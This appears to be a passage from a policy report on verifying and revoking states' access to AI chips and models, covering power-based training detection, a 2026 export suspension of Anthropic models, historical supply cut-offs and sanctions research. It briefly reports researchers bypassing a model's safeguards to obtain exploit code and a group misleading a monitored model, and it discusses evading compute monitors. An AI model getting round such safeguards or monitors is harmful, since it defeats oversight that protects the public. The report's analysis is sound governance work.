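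*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a different method, which needs no examples of cheating. The inspector records the chip's supply current while it does its permitted work, and software then flags anything that looks different. In 23 hours of recordings from one H200, the software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds.

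The monitor can fail, sometimes without any outward sign, if the initial recording leaves out some permitted work or includes forbidden work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and test the monitor regularly. The original test also used one small model, but State A's ministries might run dozens of large ones, and inspectors would have to record each one.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from one event, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor a changing sample of chips or ignore alarms that did not come from many chips at once. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a software update.

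*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. The three later experiments have started to do so, with better results than a sceptic might have expected. But two used a single chip, the third used simulated data, and none involved an opponent who was free to keep adapting.

A licensor could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text requests and answers, but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run. They think this needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. State A could no longer train large models on those machines,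 but it might accept that if it really wants them only for reading X-rays and processing tax returns.

### What was the inference for?

Outsiders cannot tell from power meters what a state is using a model for, because a model uses electricity in much the same way whether it summarises medical notes or intercepted phone calls. To find out, a person or program has to look at the content.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes automatic classifiers that would scan all of every model's inputs and outputs for research that an agreement forbids. A licensor could use similar classifiers to look for targeting or surveillance. The classifiers would cover only the chips that inspectors monitored, and inference needs so few chips that inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster. The 1,000 chips missing from State A's data centre could serve a great many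 military users.

The content of a request can also be ambiguous. A request for the fastest route for forty lorries reads the same whether they carry vaccines or shells. Knowing which ministry's account sent it helps, but an account can be misleading too. The group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025 misled the model even though the developer could monitor the service.

People are sometimes the best source on what a state uses AI for, because an officer who plans strikes with a model knows how it is used. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and governments already use them. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create one for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). Baker and colleagues warn that such programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how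 loyal they are. A training run needs a large technical staff, but a targeting office might have a dozen officers, all with security clearance and at risk of prison if they talk.

Interviews have the same limits, and State A would have to let its officials take part. Foreign intelligence agencies don't need its permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence. If the supplier state's spies reported that State A's army was misusing a model, State A could deny it, and other governments would have to decide which state to believe.

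### Three ways to set up State A's system

How much outsiders can learn about a state's use of AI depends heavily on who runs the machines and who holds the model weights. A state could use a model hosted abroad, let a foreign company run a data centre on its territory, or run its own data centre with its own copy of the weights.

| | Hosted abroad | Foreign operator in State A | State A, with its own weights |
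|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | The provider knows, and State A needs none | The operator's records, backed by visits | Visits and location checks, if State A agrees |
| Amount of computing | The provider's usage records | The operator's logs and power meters | State A's logs, tested with meters and re-runs |
| Training or inference | The provider controls what the service allows | The operator's logs, or sensors on site | Sensors, if State A agrees |
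| Purpose | The provider can examine requests, but users can mislead it | Visible if the operator runs the model, mostly hidden if it only rents out machines | State A's own account, and human sources |
| What State A exposes | Every request, to a foreign company | Some requests, and patterns of use | Little, unless it admits inspectors |

With hosted access, a licensor could answer nearly all the questions from records that already exist, so it could begin checking at once. But the provider can't see what happens outside the service. If a clerk copies the model's answers into a military planning system, the request and the account both look normal to the provider.

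Under the second arrangement, how much the operator can see depends on the contract. An operator that serves a finished model to ministries can keep logs of their requests. An operator that rents out bare machines, on which the ministries install their own software, may know little more than how many chips each customer uses. In either case, the operator's foreign staff can report a problem to a government that can protect them. The Qatar deal puts two-thirds of the chips in American-operated data centres, which gives the United States a source of information as well as a way to punish misuse.

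If State A holds its own weights, even perfect monitoring of a data centre is not enough, because the state could run another copy elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights secure enough that they never leave the building, and watching the building closely. A foreign operator could promise to do this. State A's government could too, but it would be responsible for preventing its own violations.

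### Why a state might refuse even if it has kept its promises

A state that is following the rules may still have reasons to refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that the inspections needed to reassure one side can endanger the other. An inspector who enters a military base to look for banned weapons also learns how well the base is defended. An agreement has to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a large military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

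They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. If the arming state admits no inspectors, a deal can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what the arming state can expect to lose by cheating. *S* is the benefit the two states share by avoiding conflict, λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, in which case everyone finds out, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the gain from cheating, which is the chance of success multiplied by the difference between the arming state's prospects in a conflict once armed (*W*) and its position if the deal collapses (*V*), minus the cost of arming (*k*). δ gives future gains and losses less weight than present ones.

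Admitting inspectors raises the chance of detecting cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. In the model, however, inspections may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict and worsen the inspected state's. If the shift is large, the inspecting state does better by breaking the deal and attacking.

Coe and Vaynman find the problem in three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991, although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not rely on limits that nobody inspected. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which each navy could count by spying. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly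 limited weapons they could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections only where the risk of allowing them seemed fairly small.

An inspector can count a state's missiles without seeing its war plans, but a licensor that wants to know why an army used a model would have to read the army's requests, which may contain those plans. An intelligence agency's requests could reveal whom it is watching, who its informants are and what it doesn't know. The licensed state would be giving this information to a foreign government, or to a company that a foreign government can command.

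The argument is weaker when the licensor is an ally. The UAE and the United States already share military information, and Canada's cyber security centre chose a hosted model even though the provider could see how it was used. But allies also spy on each other, and a friendly government may lose an election. Canada's centre was also using the model to look for software flaws, which is less sensitive than choosing targets.

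The trade-off is also much milder for some questions than for others. A count of chips reveals roughly how much computing power State A owns, but satellite images and trade records may reveal that anyway. A check for large training runs could disclose little beyond whether one took place. A defence ministry might therefore accept both checks and still refuse any check on what it used inference for.

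### Checks that hide the contents

Engineers are trying to let inspectors check a state's AI use without seeing the underlying data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves an AI cluster. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data that does not reveal the contents but would no longer match if someone changed the record later. State A could keep its records private and, in a dispute, open the relevant ones to show that nobody had altered them. Inspectors could test later claims against this evidence, but they would still need a reason to ask for a particular record, and State A would have to agree to open it.

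Some recent chips can also run software in a sealed area whose contents neither side can read. A licensor could put a test there, approved in advance by both sides, that compared the chip's work with the declared job and reported only whether they matched. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand a hostile government. They preferred a separate, tamper-resistant processor beside each chip, similar to remote licensing hardware others have proposed, and estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

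Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. State A would worry that chips and monitors from the supplier state contained backdoors, while the licensor would worry that State A could tamper with devices that sat in its building for years. Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine the devices closely before installing them. They also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single party can use a monitoring device as an off switch.

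These methods work best when the answer is a number or a category. They could show that a cluster stayed under 10²⁴ operations, or that it ran only an approved model. Purpose is harder to check, because a sealed classifier has to recognise forbidden use and will make mistakes. Suppose State A's ministries send 10 million requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand. It would raise 10,000 false alarms a day, and a person would have to read at least some of the flagged requests to find out which were real violations.

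Reading the flagged requests raises the secrecy problem again. State A would want its own officials to read them, but the licensor would not trust those officials. The two could appoint a few reviewers from a third country, who would read the requests inside State A and take no copies away. The tax authority and the hospitals might accept that. The defence ministry would probably refuse, and the licensor would have to decide whether a chip count and a limit on training were enough for it to keep supplying the ministry.

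## Can access be taken back from a state?

A licensor can cancel State A's permission in an afternoon, either because inspectors found a violation or because the licensor changed its policy. What State A then loses depends on how much of the technology the licensor still controls.

| What State A holds | What the licensor can stop | What State A keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | All use, within hours | Answers it has already received |
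| A data centre run by a foreign firm | All use, within hours or days, unless State A seizes the site | The building, and perhaps the machines |
| Its own chips, with the remote licensing that researchers have proposed | Licensed work, when the current licence expires | Hardware that can do only unlicensed work |
| Its own chips, without remote licensing | Repairs, software updates and new deliveries | All its present computing power |
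| A copy of the model weights | Only newer versions | The model, for good |

Chips without remote licensing become less useful only slowly. Suppose 5 per cent of State A's 100,000 chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, while the speed of new chips doubles every two years. After four years about 81,000 chips would still work, and together they would match about 20,000 new ones. State A would be well behind its rivals but could still complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations in under nine hours. Refusing to repair the chips may also have little effect. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from China, and that one of them fixed up to 500 a month.

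### Eighteen days in June 2026

The clearest test of revoking hosted access began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary by the Grenoble law professor Christakis, cites press reports that US officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, for Americans as well as foreigners, and gave it about ninety minutes. The White House AI adviser David Sacks claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or take the model down, according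 to The Peak's *Anthropic model shutdown highlights Canadian tech risks*.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The letter ordered it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Legally, this was a licence requirement. Four members of Congress understood it to be an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular item (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular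 frontier model.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. The early Glasswing partners that kept their access had a preview version of Mythos. Constantin names the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco among them.

Anthropic obeyed but objected. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the bypass was narrow, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes tests in which eight other models, one of them Chinese, produced the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own argument, but Christakis cites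 a New York Times report that some of the officials involved also came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the order. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, or to let its own foreign staff use it, according to Tech Policy Press (*Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

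The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but blocked harmless coding requests more often. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still arranging their access with the government.

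### What foreign governments lost

Japan had gained access to Mythos on the same day as Canada, ten days before the order. Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions were among those given access.

Japan lost little from the suspension, partly because it had barely begun to use its access. Finance minister Satsuki Katayama said on 16 June that Japan was still setting up a testing environment and that the suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" (Financial Services Agency of Japan, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). But four days after the order, Japan still had no precise official explanation from Washington. Katayama also worried that the three days of public release had increased the risk of attacks, and wanted Japan to get most-favoured treatment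 in whatever the United States disclosed.

By the time of a second *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), on 24 June, Japan had alternatives to Mythos. The country's three largest banks could use Google's tool for finding and repairing software flaws, and OpenAI's product was already in use. Katayama also liked that Google had data centres in Japan, so the banks would not have to send their source code abroad. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised that Mythos would return soon. Japan had replaced one supplier with two others in twelve days, but both were American, and the same kind of letter could have cut them off. That same week, OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the US government's request.

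It is less clear what Europe lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that lost access without notice. But the same article says Anthropic was still in talks with ENISA days before the order, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes only an offer. ENISA may therefore have lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was using.

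The EU had spent months negotiating with Anthropic, but after the order it had to negotiate with the White House. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reports that officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but the United States did not commit to it. Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who told the Telegraph that the request had "zero chance", and says officials expected any relaxation to apply globally.

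Several leaders took the order as a warning. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). In France, candidates from rival parties called for more support for the French developer Mistral, and governments elsewhere revived plans for their own AI.

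Christakis argues that calling this a "kill switch" aimed at Europe is a mistake. The government apparently wanted the models offline for everyone, and export control was the fastest legal tool it had. That law covers foreigners, so the order did too, and Americans lost the models as well. This explanation is persuasive about 12 June but less so about what followed, because American organisations came first when the government began to restore access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggests that the gap persisted into September, when comparable American bodies got to test a new version before release but Britain's AI Security Institute did not. ENISA received the older Mythos 5.

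The cause was a suspected flaw in the product and a disagreement between a company and its own government, not a licensee breaking a condition. The episode was therefore closer to a product recall than to a punishment. It shows how fast a supplier state can act, but not whether losing access would change a government's behavior.

### Fuel for Tarapur

India's Tarapur power station had two American reactors that entered service in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply their enriched uranium for thirty years, and India promised to use only American fuel in them and to accept inspections there.

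The United States never showed that India had misused the Tarapur reactors, and the plutonium in India's 1974 explosion came from a different reactor. But in 1978 the US Congress made inspection of all of a country's nuclear facilities a condition of fuel exports, even under existing agreements. Countries had about two years to comply, and India refused. In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected India's next fuel applications. President Carter overruled the commission. The House of Representatives voted to stop the shipment, but the Senate let it go ahead by 48 votes to 46.

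The argument continued until 1982, when the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. India kept the reactors, the electricity and the used fuel. After France adopted the American condition, China and then Russia sold India fuel for the plant. India never accepted inspection of all its facilities, and it tested more bombs in 1998.

The United States did have a reason to accept France as a replacement supplier. India had argued that if the Americans stopped supplying fuel, it would no longer be bound by the 1963 agreement, including the inspections and the restrictions on extracting plutonium from used fuel. French supply on the same terms kept the inspectors in Tarapur. A licensor that cuts State A off completely might lose its right to inspect when it has the most reason to use it.

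### Turkey and the F-35

The United States had far more control over the F-35, a stealth fighter that it developed with eight partner countries. Turkey joined in 2002 and planned to buy about 100 of the aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials warned that if Turkey operated both, the S-400 could be used to collect data on how to detect the jet.

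Turkey went ahead, and the first S-400 components arrived in July 2019. Five days later, the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme. Turkey formally owned a few F-35s, but they were still in the United States, where its pilots were training. The aircraft stayed there when the pilots went home. The US Air Force later bought eight jets built for Turkey, which had paid about $1.4 billion into the programme.

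No other supplier could offer Turkey a similar aircraft. Turkey put more effort into its own fighter, the KAAN, which first flew in 2024 with American engines, and in 2025 it ordered 20 Typhoons from Britain. Turkey test-fired the S-400 in 2020 and still owned it at the end of 2025, although it reportedly kept the system in storage for much of that time.

The removal also hurt the United States. The Pentagon estimated that moving production of the Turkish parts would cost at least $500 million, and it kept buying some of them well after its planned cut-off date because other factories were not ready.

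The conditions for revoking Turkey's access to the F-35 were close to ideal. The terms were clear, Turkey had two years of warning, the supplier held every aircraft, and no one else sold an equivalent. Turkey still chose the Russian S-400 air defense system. Its leaders may have doubted that the Americans would follow through, or they may have valued the S-400 more. A licensor with full control over a technology can still fail to change a government's mind about something that government considers more important.

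### When a company cuts off a foreign army

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. In September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

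Microsoft's customer privacy rules prevented it from reading the unit's data, so it relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the unit had used and where. An earlier review, which Microsoft published in May, had found no evidence of misuse. Microsoft had run the machines throughout, but it learned what they were used for only from journalists with inside sources.

The cut-off was narrow, and Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity services. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use another American cloud company. Microsoft had enforced its own rule, but the surveillance could continue with another supplier. Revoking a licence held by the state would have stopped the surveillance only if the other cloud companies, or their government, had also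 refused the unit.

### When the customer is the company's own government

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed over how the department could use Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of people in the United States and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted a contract allowing any lawful use.

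The department argued that law already governs what soldiers and spies may do, and that elected officials and courts answer for it. It said a supplier with a veto could interfere in the middle of an operation, for reasons voters had not approved. Officials also said they had no plans to use Claude in either of the two ways, so they thought the restriction protected nobody and set a bad precedent.

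Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from scattered records that the government may legally buy. And if officials really had no plans for either use, the restriction would not interfere with their work.

Both sides had a point, and they disagreed mainly about whom to trust when the law is out of date. The department's argument is stronger in a country with working courts and a free press, and weaker for uses kept secret from them. The problem with Anthropic's argument is that a company that can refuse surveillance can later permit it, and the public has no say in either decision.

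Anthropic never switched anything off. The government stopped buying from it and then punished it with the label "supply chain risk", which no American company had been given before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic sued in March. Two law professors quoted in International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* described the department's approach as the start of a "partial nationalisation" of the AI industry. On 5 June a presidential directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Yet Anthropic's engineers were reportedly still helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos, and after meeting Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit in June, the president stopped calling the company a security threat.

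Microsoft could enforce its terms against Israel because Israel had little power over the rest of Microsoft's business, whereas Anthropic's customer was its own government, which could threaten the whole company. A firm that licenses AI to State A will therefore be able to enforce its rules more easily against State A than against the firm's own government.

### Leverage and dependence

A licensor wants to be able to withdraw access easily, but a licensee wants to be sure that nobody can. Hosted access suits the licensor, but a dispute on another continent could shut down State A's health service. A copy of the weights would protect the hospitals from this, but the licensor would have to settle every inspection right and condition before handing them over, or refuse to supply the model at all.

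Hosted access does not always give the licensor more leverage as time passes. In the first month, State A could replace the model easily, as Japan's banks did. After five years, its ministries would have built software around the model, and some of the staff who used to do the work by hand would have left. Losing access would then hurt the state much more, but it would also hurt patients and taxpayers, so a decent licensor would be more reluctant to cut it off. State A's army might guess this and risk losing access.

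Withdrawing access can also weaken the power to do so. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school says that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage its allies to depend less on American AI later. The reason for a withdrawal matters as much as how often it happens. If State A expects to lose access only when it breaks a condition, it has a reason to keep its promises. If it might also lose access because of a flaw in the product or an argument in Washington, keeping its promises protects it less, and it has more reason to spend money on alternatives.

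### Fairer ways to withdraw access

Any fair procedure has to separate these reasons, because some require faster action than others. A year's notice suits a change of policy, while a proven military breach calls for immediate suspension. A dangerous flaw in the model also needs an immediate response, since attackers could exploit it during a notice period.

Even when the licensor can't give notice, it can give reasons quickly. In June the letter to Anthropic gave no details, and Japan was still waiting for an explanation four days later. A licence could require a short written explanation to each affected government within, say, 48 hours. The supplier might have to leave out secret evidence, but it could at least tell State A whether it was accusing State A of anything.

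Suspension can also be partial. Microsoft disabled some services for one unit and left the rest. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, and a licensor could similarly move a ministry under suspicion to a weaker model instead of closing its account. The category used to restrict access also matters. Anthropic could not check nationality, the criterion in the order of 12 June, but it could check the organisations listed in the letter of 26 June. Mythos 5 had only a small group of vetted users from the start, so the government could probably have exempted trusted ones, including allied agencies, on the first day. That would not have worked for Fable 5, which anyone could use.

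Gradual suspension works less well if State A's ministries cooperate. If the licensor moved the defence ministry to a weaker model, an officer there could ask a friend at the tax authority to submit the ministry's requests. The licensor would have to watch for sudden changes in the requests sent from other accounts.

Independent review would have mattered most in June. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The four members of Congress had already asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, its technical evaluation and its review process. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who decides which users get access, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded users have. It contrasts the classified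 threshold in a US executive order of 2 June with the EU's AI Act, which publishes the legal basis for its regulators to examine a model.

The main factual dispute in June was whether other models could do the same thing, which reviewers could have settled fairly quickly. They would also have needed a scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A common scale would help, but these companies would be grading flaws in their own products, so governments should at least appoint the people who apply it.

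A supplier state is unlikely to wait for outside approval before acting on what it believes is an emergency, and it should not have to. The review could come afterwards, with a deadline, so that a suspension lapses unless the reviewers confirm the reason for it. State A's licence might set out the rules like this:

| Reason for withdrawal | When it takes effect | What stops | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
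| Dangerous flaw in the model | At once | The flawed model. An older one takes over. | Technical reviewers decide within 14 days, or access returns |
| Suspected breach by one ministry | After 72 hours, so State A can reply | That ministry's use of the strongest model | Reviewers decide within 30 days, or access returns |
| Proven breach by one ministry | At once | That ministry's accounts, and new chip deliveries | State A can appeal while the suspension continues |
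| Change in the supplier's policy | After a year | Everything, if the supplier wishes | Only on whether the supplier gave proper notice |

Fourteen days is shorter than the eighteen that the June controls lasted. The supplier state could still avoid the year's notice by calling a change of policy a "flaw", and the reviewers would have to be willing to contradict it. They could not force it to restore access, but a public finding against the supplier would make it harder for it to sell to other governments on the same terms.

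State A could also protect itself with a reserve, as India did after Tarapur. In a nuclear agreement signed with India in 2008, the United States promised to support a strategic reserve of fuel for India's reactors and, if supplies still failed, to bring together friendly countries such as France and Russia to restore them. The agreement also requires a year's notice of termination. Some members of Congress feared that a large reserve would let India test another bomb without suffering from a fuel cutoff, and US law now calls for a reserve no bigger than the reactors reasonably need.

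The AI equivalent would be a copy of an older model's weights, stored in State A with enough chips to run it. The government could use it if the licensor cut off access without a confirmed reason. In 2025, Microsoft similarly promised European customers that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services. A model that is good enough to read X-rays but well behind the best would keep State A's hospitals open without giving away the licensor's most valuable technology. Unlike reactor fuel, the reserve would never run out, and State A's army could use it too.

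## Do sanctions make states comply?

State A's army may keep using the chips and models it already has after the licensor cuts off everything else. The licensor could then penalise State A in ways unrelated to AI, such as restricting its oil exports, freezing money its central bank holds abroad or denying its officials visas. Governments have imposed such penalties, known as sanctions, hundreds of times since 1914 to change other governments' behaviour, so there is far more evidence about sanctions than about withdrawing AI.

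### Who can impose them

The UN Security Council has the widest reach because it can order every UN member to freeze a country's assets, stop selling it arms or cut off its trade. A committee of Council members oversees each set of sanctions, usually with a panel of experts who investigate and report on violations.

Groups of states can act without the Council. European Union sanctions bind companies in all 27 member countries, but their governments must first agree, and everyone outside the group can keep trading with the target.

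One state can also act alone by forbidding its own banks and companies to deal with the target. The United States often threatens to penalise foreigners who do so too, a practice known as secondary sanctions. A bank in Dubai that handles payments for a sanctioned country risks losing its access to the dollar, and most banks facing that risk give up the sanctioned country. According to The New York Times (2022), the United States accounts for 42 per cent of sanctions cases since 1950, the European Union for 12 per cent and the UN for 7 per cent.

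The UN's share is small partly because the permanent members can veto sanctions. The United States and China would therefore never face UN sanctions for misusing AI, and a government that one of them wanted to protect would probably avoid them too.

A veto can also weaken sanctions that the Council adopted years ago. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on North Korea. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN lost its main source of reports on who was breaking them.

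### Counting successes

The best-known count, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), is based on 174 case studies. In a later essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Hufbauer counted 224 sanctions episodes over a century, about a third of which succeeded.

Hufbauer's team gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. An episode could therefore count as a success with two scores of 3, meaning a "somewhat successful" result and a "modest contribution" from sanctions.

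*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) reviews an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* and argues that its count of 40 successes in 115 cases is far too high. Pape counts a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession came after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and there is no more credible explanation for it.

Only five cases passed. Pape found that force had settled 18 of the others, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear. Some of the five were also very small, such as El Salvador agreeing not to release three prisoners and Canada agreeing not to move an embassy. After dropping trade disputes, wartime blockades and double entries from the whole list, Pape had 85 valid cases and a success rate of 6 per cent.

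Most of the gap between a third and 6 per cent comes from how Hufbauer's team and Pape treated cases involving force. Governments often impose sanctions and threaten war at the same time. Hufbauer's team gave sanctions credit for contributing, while Pape gave them none if force could explain the result. Pape's choices are debatable too. In 1956 Britain and France abandoned their attack on Egypt under American financial pressure, but Pape credits a Soviet nuclear threat. Many historians would side with Hufbauer's team, because the pound was collapsing and Washington was refusing to help. Elliott, a member of the team, defended the study in the same journal, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

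A licensor that wants to know whether sanctions alone would stop State A's army should look at Pape's figure, but Hufbauer's is more relevant if the licensor would combine sanctions with other kinds of pressure.

*The Global Sanctions Data Base Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025), a newer and much larger collection, lists 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The New York Times reported that, by this data, governments achieved their goals at least partly in about half of cases and fully in about 35 per cent. These rates may be too high, because the data base relies heavily on official statements and press reports to judge success, and governments rarely announce that their own sanctions have failed. The change over time may be more reliable than the rates themselves. The first release, *The global sanctions data base* (Felbermayr, Yalcin and colleagues), showed the success rate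 rising until 1995 and falling after that.

Hufbauer's figures are most useful for comparing kinds of cases, since the same generous scoring applies to all of them.

| Sanctions episodes in Hufbauer's count | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Against a state with previously cordial relations | 46% |
| Against a state with previously neutral relations | 33% |
| Against a state with previously hostile relations | 18% |
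| Against democracies | 47% |
| Against autocracies | 27% |
| For a modest change of policy, since 1970 | 16 of 35 |
| To disrupt a military adventure, since 1970 | 0 of 10 |
| By the United States acting alone, since 1970 | 11 of 54 |

The economic damage sanctions do is a poor predictor of whether they succeed. Pape found no statistically significant link between how much national income a target lost and whether it conceded. Iraq lost nearly half its income in the 1990s and did not concede. Rulers can also shift the losses onto people with no influence, as in white-ruled Rhodesia, where black incomes fell under sanctions while white living standards rose.

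### The threats that nobody counts

All these counts may leave out governments that back down as soon as they are threatened with sanctions, because no sanctions are then imposed. The governments that remain are those that went ahead despite the threat.

Suppose 100 states hold AI licences. Sixty would never break the terms, and the other 40 are tempted to. The threat of sanctions deters 30 of those 40. The remaining ten break the terms, and sanctions make one of them stop. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy changed the behaviour of 31 of the 40 tempted states, or about 78 per cent. But the researcher can't easily distinguish the 30 deterred states from the 60 that never wanted to cheat, and crediting the threat with all 90 would exaggerate its effect threefold.

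*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* records threats as well as imposed sanctions, which addresses part of the problem. Drezner, who studies economic coercion, writes in Cato Unbound that sanctions are far more likely to work before governments impose them than after. The dataset still leaves out cases in which nobody had to make an explicit threat because the law already made the consequences plain.

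In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions on countries seeking nuclear weapons a credible prospect. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) compares countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiles a list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studies South Korea and Taiwan in detail. It finds that after the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States for trade and security became less likely to start a weapons programme, although sanctions failed to stop programmes that were already running. The governments that did start programmes were isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions Washington actually imposed nearly always seemed to fail.

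This is the best evidence that a licence could work through the threat of penalties. The main difficulty is that states dependent on the United States usually also have its protection. The American troops in South Korea, for example, give it a reason not to build a bomb as well as a reason to fear Washington. An AI licence would offer no such protection unless the licensor were also an ally.

Individual cases are also hard to score. Hufbauer credits threats with turning both South Korea and Taiwan away from nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Pape agrees about South Korea, which cancelled a plant for separating plutonium, but counts Taiwan as a failure because it kept reprocessing fuel after promising to stop.

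### Iran and the return of UN sanctions

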